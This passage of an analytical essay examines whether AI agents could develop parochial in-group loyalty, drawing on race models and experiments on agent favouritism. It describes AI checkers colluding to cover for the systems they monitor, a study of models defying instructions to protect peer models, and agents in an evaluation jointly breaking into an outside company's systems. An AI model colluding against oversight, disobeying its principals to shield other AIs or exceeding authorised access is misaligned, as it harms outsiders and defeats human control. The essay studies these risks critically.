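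People can stop being useful as workers and still own the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide which agents keep running. An agent that needs its owner's approval to keep running has a reason to cooperate with the owner, however slow the owner is. Humans would stop being worth cooperating with only after they had lost this control, so their lack of usefulness as workers cannot explain how they lose it.

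Hendrycks separately argues that companies under competitive pressure hand one decision after another to AIs because human oversight is slow and expensive. This seems a more plausible way for humans to lose control, and it does not require AIs to be loyal to each other.

### Harm without hostility

The claim that exclusion can harm people is the best supported of the four premises, and it does not depend on a theory of evolution. Dafoe and colleagues point out that when some agents get better at cooperating, those outside the group may end up worse off. For example, online reputation systems help criminals trust one another, and bidders who agree not to compete at an auction take money from the seller even if they do not dislike the seller.

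The auction is an example of collusion, which Hammond and colleagues say generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at someone else's expense. They use the word more broadly for AI, to cover any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it may be hard to say whether a simple program intends anything, and partly because existing laws may not cover what it does.

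Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, many of which began using software in 2017 that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other data. The profit margins of stations that adopted it rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. Motorists paid more, although no hostility toward them was involved.

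Collusion could also undermine several proposed safety methods that use one AI system to check another's work. These methods would fail if the checker covered up for the system it was checking, whether out of loyalty to other AIs or because it had learned that approving everything earns it a higher score.

Hammond and colleagues think evolution plausibly gave humans conflict-prone traits, including a tendency toward spite against out-groups, and they cite Rusch's review among other works on this. They suggest that competitive training could produce similar traits in AI. Suppose developers reward an agent for its lead over a rival instead of its own score. An action that takes 1 point from the agent and 3 from the rival would then count as a gain of 2 instead of a loss of 1, so the agent would learn to give up points to hurt its rival.

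Of the mechanisms discussed here, training that rewards relative performance comes closest to parochialism as Choi and Bowles define it. But the rivals in this training are usually other AIs, so an agent would need to take a further step to turn on humans. Hammond and colleagues also leave open whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict.

### The case for better cooperation

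Dafoe and colleagues take the danger of exclusion seriously, but they give three arguments for their starting hypothesis that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill are usually good on balance.

- Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. If nearly everyone gets better at cooperating, the benefits will probably outweigh the harm.
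- Skill at coercion tends to cancel out when both sides gain it, just as two chess players who train equally hard remain evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up, and people benefit from helping others learn to cooperate.
- Larger cooperative structures seem to have done better over time than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, and tribes gave way to cities and states.

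The first argument is convincing as long as humans are among those who cooperate better, contrary to the exclusion argument. The second depends on both sides improving at a similar rate, so it is much weaker if AI agents become far better than people at bargaining or deception. Dafoe and colleagues also say this second argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth, though they think deterrence often restrains destructive coercion as well.

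The historical argument is weaker than it looks because many states grew by conquest, and Dafoe and colleagues themselves say that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions. A cooperating group can also grow without admitting a particular outsider, as human societies have become much larger without sharing the gains with cattle.

Even so, the hypothesis is useful in practice because it draws attention to who gains the skill. An AI agent that bargains well for its user could benefit both the user and the other party. The same ability becomes a threat if only a few companies have it, or if agents use it to make deals that their users cannot see.

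### Laboratories and states as rival groups

Hendrycks traces the danger from AI agents to competition between the companies and nations that build them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that competition as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

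A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e = 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a team can win only by skipping so many safety precautions that its AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If the team holds back, a rival will win with a perfectly safe AI. The risky win is worth 0.6 to the team. With an enmity of 0.2, the rival's win is worth 0.8 to the team, so it should hold back. With an enmity of 0.5, the rival's win is worth only 0.5, so the team prefers to take the risk. In general, a team with enmity e prefers its own win at safety s to a rival's safe win whenever s > 1 − e.

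To find out how much safety teams would choose, Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest version has n teams, none of which knows how capable any team is, including itself. Capabilities range from 0 to μ. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

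s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose full safety. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Enmity | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A race with enough competitors can be dangerous even if they feel little ill will toward each other. Ten teams with mild enmity run the same risk as two teams that see each other's success as a catastrophe.

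### Rivalry is not the same as hostility

The number e, called "enmity", includes any reason for minding that a rival wins, not only hatred. A company might mind because it would lose profits, and a government might mind because it fears what the other side would do with a powerful AI. Neither has to wish its rival harm. Böhm and colleagues excluded self-interest from their measure of parochialism, but e can include it, so a race to cut corners is not evidence of parochialism.

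A team that preferred a disaster to its rival's success would be unmistakably hostile. Its enmity would be above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not analyse.

The right remedy depends on the motive. Companies worried about profits could agree to share them. Governments that fear each other's plans might need inspections, or limits that each side can check. Better personal relations between leaders would help most where the problem is dislike.

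Rivalry can also strengthen cooperation within each group, as it does in the Choi–Bowles model. Dafoe and colleagues call competition between groups one of the greatest drivers of cooperative ability. They suggest it might be a good way to train AI agents to cooperate, although the agents could also learn coercion. Engineers who believe they are racing for their country may likewise work longer hours and share ideas more freely, but they may also hesitate to delay a release over a safety concern, because waiting would help the other side. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this effect because they treat each team as a single decision-maker.

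In the Choi–Bowles model of prehistoric war, the winners take the losers' land, whereas in the enmity model of the AI race, a disaster is equally bad for every team, including the one that caused it. Even people who care only about their own group therefore have a strong reason to want safety, unless they think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

Political rhetoric can encourage that belief. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". American officials now speak mainly of a race with China, and the White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Leaders may talk this way to win funding or votes, without particularly hating the other country. But if the other side's success would mean world domination, e is close to 1, and almost any risk looks acceptable.

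Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. In the table above, merging five teams into two cuts the risk from 80% to 50% when enmity is at its maximum. Hendrycks hopes that a shared danger will bring rivals together, and urges companies and nations to treat AI as that danger. This would make good use of in-group psychology by treating all of humanity as the in-group.

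Openness between rivals can also raise the risk of disaster in the enmity model. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. Yet if companies agreed to limit how capable their AI may become, they would need some measure of what a rival's models can do to check that it was keeping to the limit. Sharing that information is therefore safest if the companies have already agreed on limits that they will keep.

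## Experiments on in-group favouritism among AI agents

Researchers have tested language models with many of the experiments that psychologists use on people, including the minimal-group design, which divides participants into groups by meaningless labels. Favouring its own group does not make an agent a parochial altruist in the Choi–Bowles sense, which also requires sacrifice and hostility to outsiders. None of the experiments below measured all three in the same agents, and only some had human outsiders.

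### When the outsiders are human

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and split them into two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others and received nothing itself. Low-numbered options favoured the recipient from the agent's own group, and the middle options were roughly even. In one version, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while option 1 gave the in-group recipient 18 and the out-group recipient 6.

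When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice was close to 7. When one was an insider and the other an outsider, it fell to between 2.8 and 4.7, depending on the payoffs. Wang and colleagues then told agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the favouritism disappeared, with averages of 6.7 to 7.0. The favouritism returned, with averages of 2.2 to 6.5, when the agents doubted that the others were human. The researchers created that doubt by altering the agents' beliefs, so the result does not show how an agent behaves when it is unsure for ordinary reasons.

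Wang and colleagues think the bias comes from human text, and that a separate norm suppresses it when an agent recognises a human. If so, the restraint is unreliable, because an agent working online often cannot tell whether it is dealing with a person. But no people took part, and the prompts gave the agents the role of middle-school students, so it is unclear whether the agents saw AI systems as their own group.

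It is also unclear whether the agents were helping insiders or hurting outsiders, because every option that gave the insider more gave the outsider less. The people in Halevy's game, by contrast, could help their own group without harming the other. The agents' favouritism was strongest where giving the insider more took the least from the outsider, which is more consistent with helping insiders than with hurting outsiders.

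Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, looked instead at whose opinion a model follows. They gave nine sets of multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly on its own, then showed it the answers of seven invented participants who all chose the same wrong option. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to that option.

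| Label on the seven participants | Model switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| Models of another family (GPT) | 6.9% |

The models gave extra weight to AI assistants. They did not significantly discount humans, since the drop from 13.3% to 11.8% could easily be chance. In a comparable experiment on people, published by Abrams and colleagues in 1990, conformity rose by 26 percentage points, from 32% to 58%, when the majority came from the participant's own group. The corresponding rise for the models was about 4 points.

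The last row of the table counts against a general solidarity among AIs, because the models discounted a majority from another AI family but not a human majority. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to take human input seriously, or that the models assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

More worryingly, when six AI assistants gave a wrong answer, the model sided with them more often if a lone human gave the right answer than if nobody dissented. A human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved something might similarly make a model more likely to side with the AIs. However, when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%, and the differences between AI and human majorities were no longer significant.

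This experiment measured trust, and nobody gained or lost anything from the answers. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a choice closer to a decision with economic consequences. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films based on written descriptions. In each pair, a human had written one description and a language model had written the other. Because some models tended to pick whichever text came first, the researchers showed every pair in both orders. They also asked people to choose, to check whether the AI-written text was simply better.

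| Share choosing the AI-written text | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The models preferred AI-written text more than people did in every comparison but one. The human figures are rough, since they come from only 13 research assistants, with six judging each type of text. The models are also several generations old.

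Nobody told the models who had written what, so they may have preferred a familiar style without treating its author as a member of their own group. The effect on a human seller would be the same either way. Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for AI writing help just to avoid losing out, which is the kind of harm the exclusion argument predicts.

### What makes agents favour their group

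In the experiments so far, agents gave up nothing by favouring an insider. Chen tested what happens when they have to give something up, using fifteen OpenAI models and, for the main tests, three of Anthropic's Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between insiders and outsiders. Each agent then made a series of one-off choices about how to divide ten points. Favouritism is the number of points given to the insider minus the number given to the outsider.

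In the twelve OpenAI models that showed a sizeable effect, a group label with no history produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism when agents could not keep any points, and about 2 when they could. For GPT-4o mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, favouritism fell from 2.7 points to 1.5. Experiments in which agents cannot keep points therefore reproduce the label effect, but they probably exaggerate how much favouritism agents would show when giving points away leaves them with fewer.

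Shared history mattered more. When giving had a cost, ten rounds of shared history added 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect extended to strangers with the same group label.

Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side. These are the results for five of the models:

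| Favouritism, in points | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The agents showed almost no favouritism after an even-handed history, and in every model they favoured the other group when their own group had done so. Agents with a fixed loyalty to their group, like the inherited disposition in the Choi–Bowles model, should have kept favouring it at least after the even-handed history. Chen bases the conformity explanation on these results. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, because it copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own side.

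Conformity can still make favouritism persist, since each agent that copies it gives the others another example to copy. Conformity can also keep a group fair. In groups with a real history, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, apparently because it started with even splits and then saw only even splits.

An individual's reputation could outweigh group membership. Chen had each agent choose between an insider who had been stingy to it and an outsider who had been generous. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest favored the insider.

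The Choi–Bowles model also suggests that an outside threat would strengthen loyalty. In one of Chen's experiments, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose in some models and fell in others. When Chen added a neutral third group and let agents give up three of their ten points to join another group, every agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-6 Astra did so, and most of those that left joined the neutral group. A parochial altruist would have sacrificed points to defend its group, not to leave it, although the game gave agents no way to fight back.

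When Chen rewrote the prompt as plain prose, the effect of history disappeared in some of the small and mid-sized models, but it held in the nine stronger models under every wording. No participant was human or labelled as human.

Chen's agents could withhold points from outsiders but not attack them. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, gave agents openly unfriendly options. Twenty agents, running on one of six small open-weight models, interacted for 500 turns. On each turn an agent could compliment another, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise.

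When group labels were visible, agents directed more of their friendly actions at insiders and in most models were more often neutral towards outsiders. Criticism and gossip did not become more common overall. By the end, agents trusted insiders more than outsiders by 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. The gap was close to zero when the labels were hidden. Lee also tested whether scarcity would sharpen the division by limiting how often agents could cooperate or offer alliances. These limits did not increase favouritism in any model.

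In one of Lee's models, Falcon, trust in insiders stayed at 0.67 while trust in outsiders fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The outsiders were harmed by neglect rather than hostility. Neglect can do real damage over thousands of interactions, but an auditor who counted only hostile acts would miss it.

### Rivalry between groups

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups sustain cooperation only in combination. They had six agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and ran the experiment with three small models in turn. In the first condition, each agent played all the others for its own score. In the second, two teams of three competed, and agents played only against the other team. In the third, agents also played their teammates. The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative.

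| Model | Repeated dealings | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when both conditions applied, and the increase came mainly from matches between teammates. Cogito did not follow this pattern. It also did worse on questions about the game, so Tonini and Galke suspect it had not understood the rules well.

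The instructions could explain much of this result, because the researchers told agents in the team conditions to aim for the highest group score. Two teammates earned 6 points between them if both cooperated, 5 if one refused and 2 if both refused, so cooperating with a teammate was the way to follow the instructions. The comparison with group competition alone is also uneven, because agents in that condition never met a teammate. In the combined condition, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, so average cooperation could rise even if agents treated outsiders exactly as before. The experiment shows that some models can pursue a team goal, but it is weak evidence that rivalry itself makes them favor teammates.

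### What imitation of human text could explain

Language models learn from human writing, much of it about families, nations, teams and their enemies, so they could reproduce human in-group favouritism without having evolved it.

The best evidence for this comes from Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", 2,000 for each model, and used a separate program to classify each one as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could complete the bare phrases, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". Human-written sentences from the kind of web text used to train models showed the same pattern, with differences of 68% and 70%.

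Hu and colleagues then trained several families of models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The models became far more biased, with differences of 361% for positive sentences and 550% for negative ones. When the researchers removed the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they" before training a small model on the same posts, its bias ended up at or below its original level. Models given extra training to match human preferences also tended to be less biased.

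Imitation could explain why a meaningless label is enough to trigger favouritism, since accounts of people siding with their own group are common in the training text. Training to help people could explain the restraint towards humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that reasoning weakens the effect because a statistical habit is easier to override than an evolved drive.

However, people in minimal-group experiments tend to favour their own side, so Chen's agents could not have produced the reversed results just by reciting what people usually do. They must also have been copying the behaviour recorded in their prompts.

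*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted against their instructions to protect another model. This too may be imitation of protective human behaviour rather than loyalty. A co-author quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* said that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive.

An imitated bias can still harm people, but developers may be able to weaken it by changing the training text, the prompt or the behaviour that agents see around them. If favouritism came instead from selection among competing agents, those changes might not last, because the agents that favoured each other would keep spreading.

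### Agents outside the laboratory

The agents in these games could not exchange their points for anything. A deployed agent may control money, have access to computer systems and work with the same partners for months. It might also count any of several parties as its own group, including its user, its employer, copies of the same model and AI systems in general. In the experiments, researchers chose the group and named it in the prompt, so the results cannot show which group an agent would side with when its user's interests conflict with those of another AI.

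Agents can form a group without being assigned to one. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had separate tasks, but they shared discoveries, divided up the work, adopted one another's goals and sometimes called themselves a "collective". Soffer and colleagues add that the pressure to conform extended to "bravely dying for the collective".

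That sounds like self-sacrifice for a group, and the break-in harmed an outsider, but other explanations are possible. The agents were already trying to complete hacking tasks, and pooling their discoveries would have helped with that whether or not they cared about the group. Talk of dying for a collective is also common in the fiction that models learn from. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give agents a choice between their own task and the group's, and a chance to help the group without harming anyone outside it.

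The table compares the experiments with the definition of parochial altruism. Only Chen's agents clearly gave something up for insiders, and they had no way to attack outsiders.

| Experiment | Favoured own group? | Harmed outsiders? | Paid a cost for the group? | Humans as out-group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, but not against humans unless in doubt | Only as the price of helping insiders | No | In name only |
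| Soffer and colleagues | Followed AI majorities slightly more | Not measured | No | In name only |
| Laurito and colleagues | Preferred AI-written text | Passed over human writers | No | Yes, but unlabelled |
| Chen | Yes, if the group had done so | No means of attack | Yes, in points | No |
| Lee | Yes, when labels were visible | Neglect, with no rise in criticism or gossip | No | No |
| Tonini and Galke | Two of three models, clearly | Cooperated less with them | Unclear, since the prompt set a team goal | No |
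| Hu and colleagues | In wording | In wording | No | "They" was unspecified |
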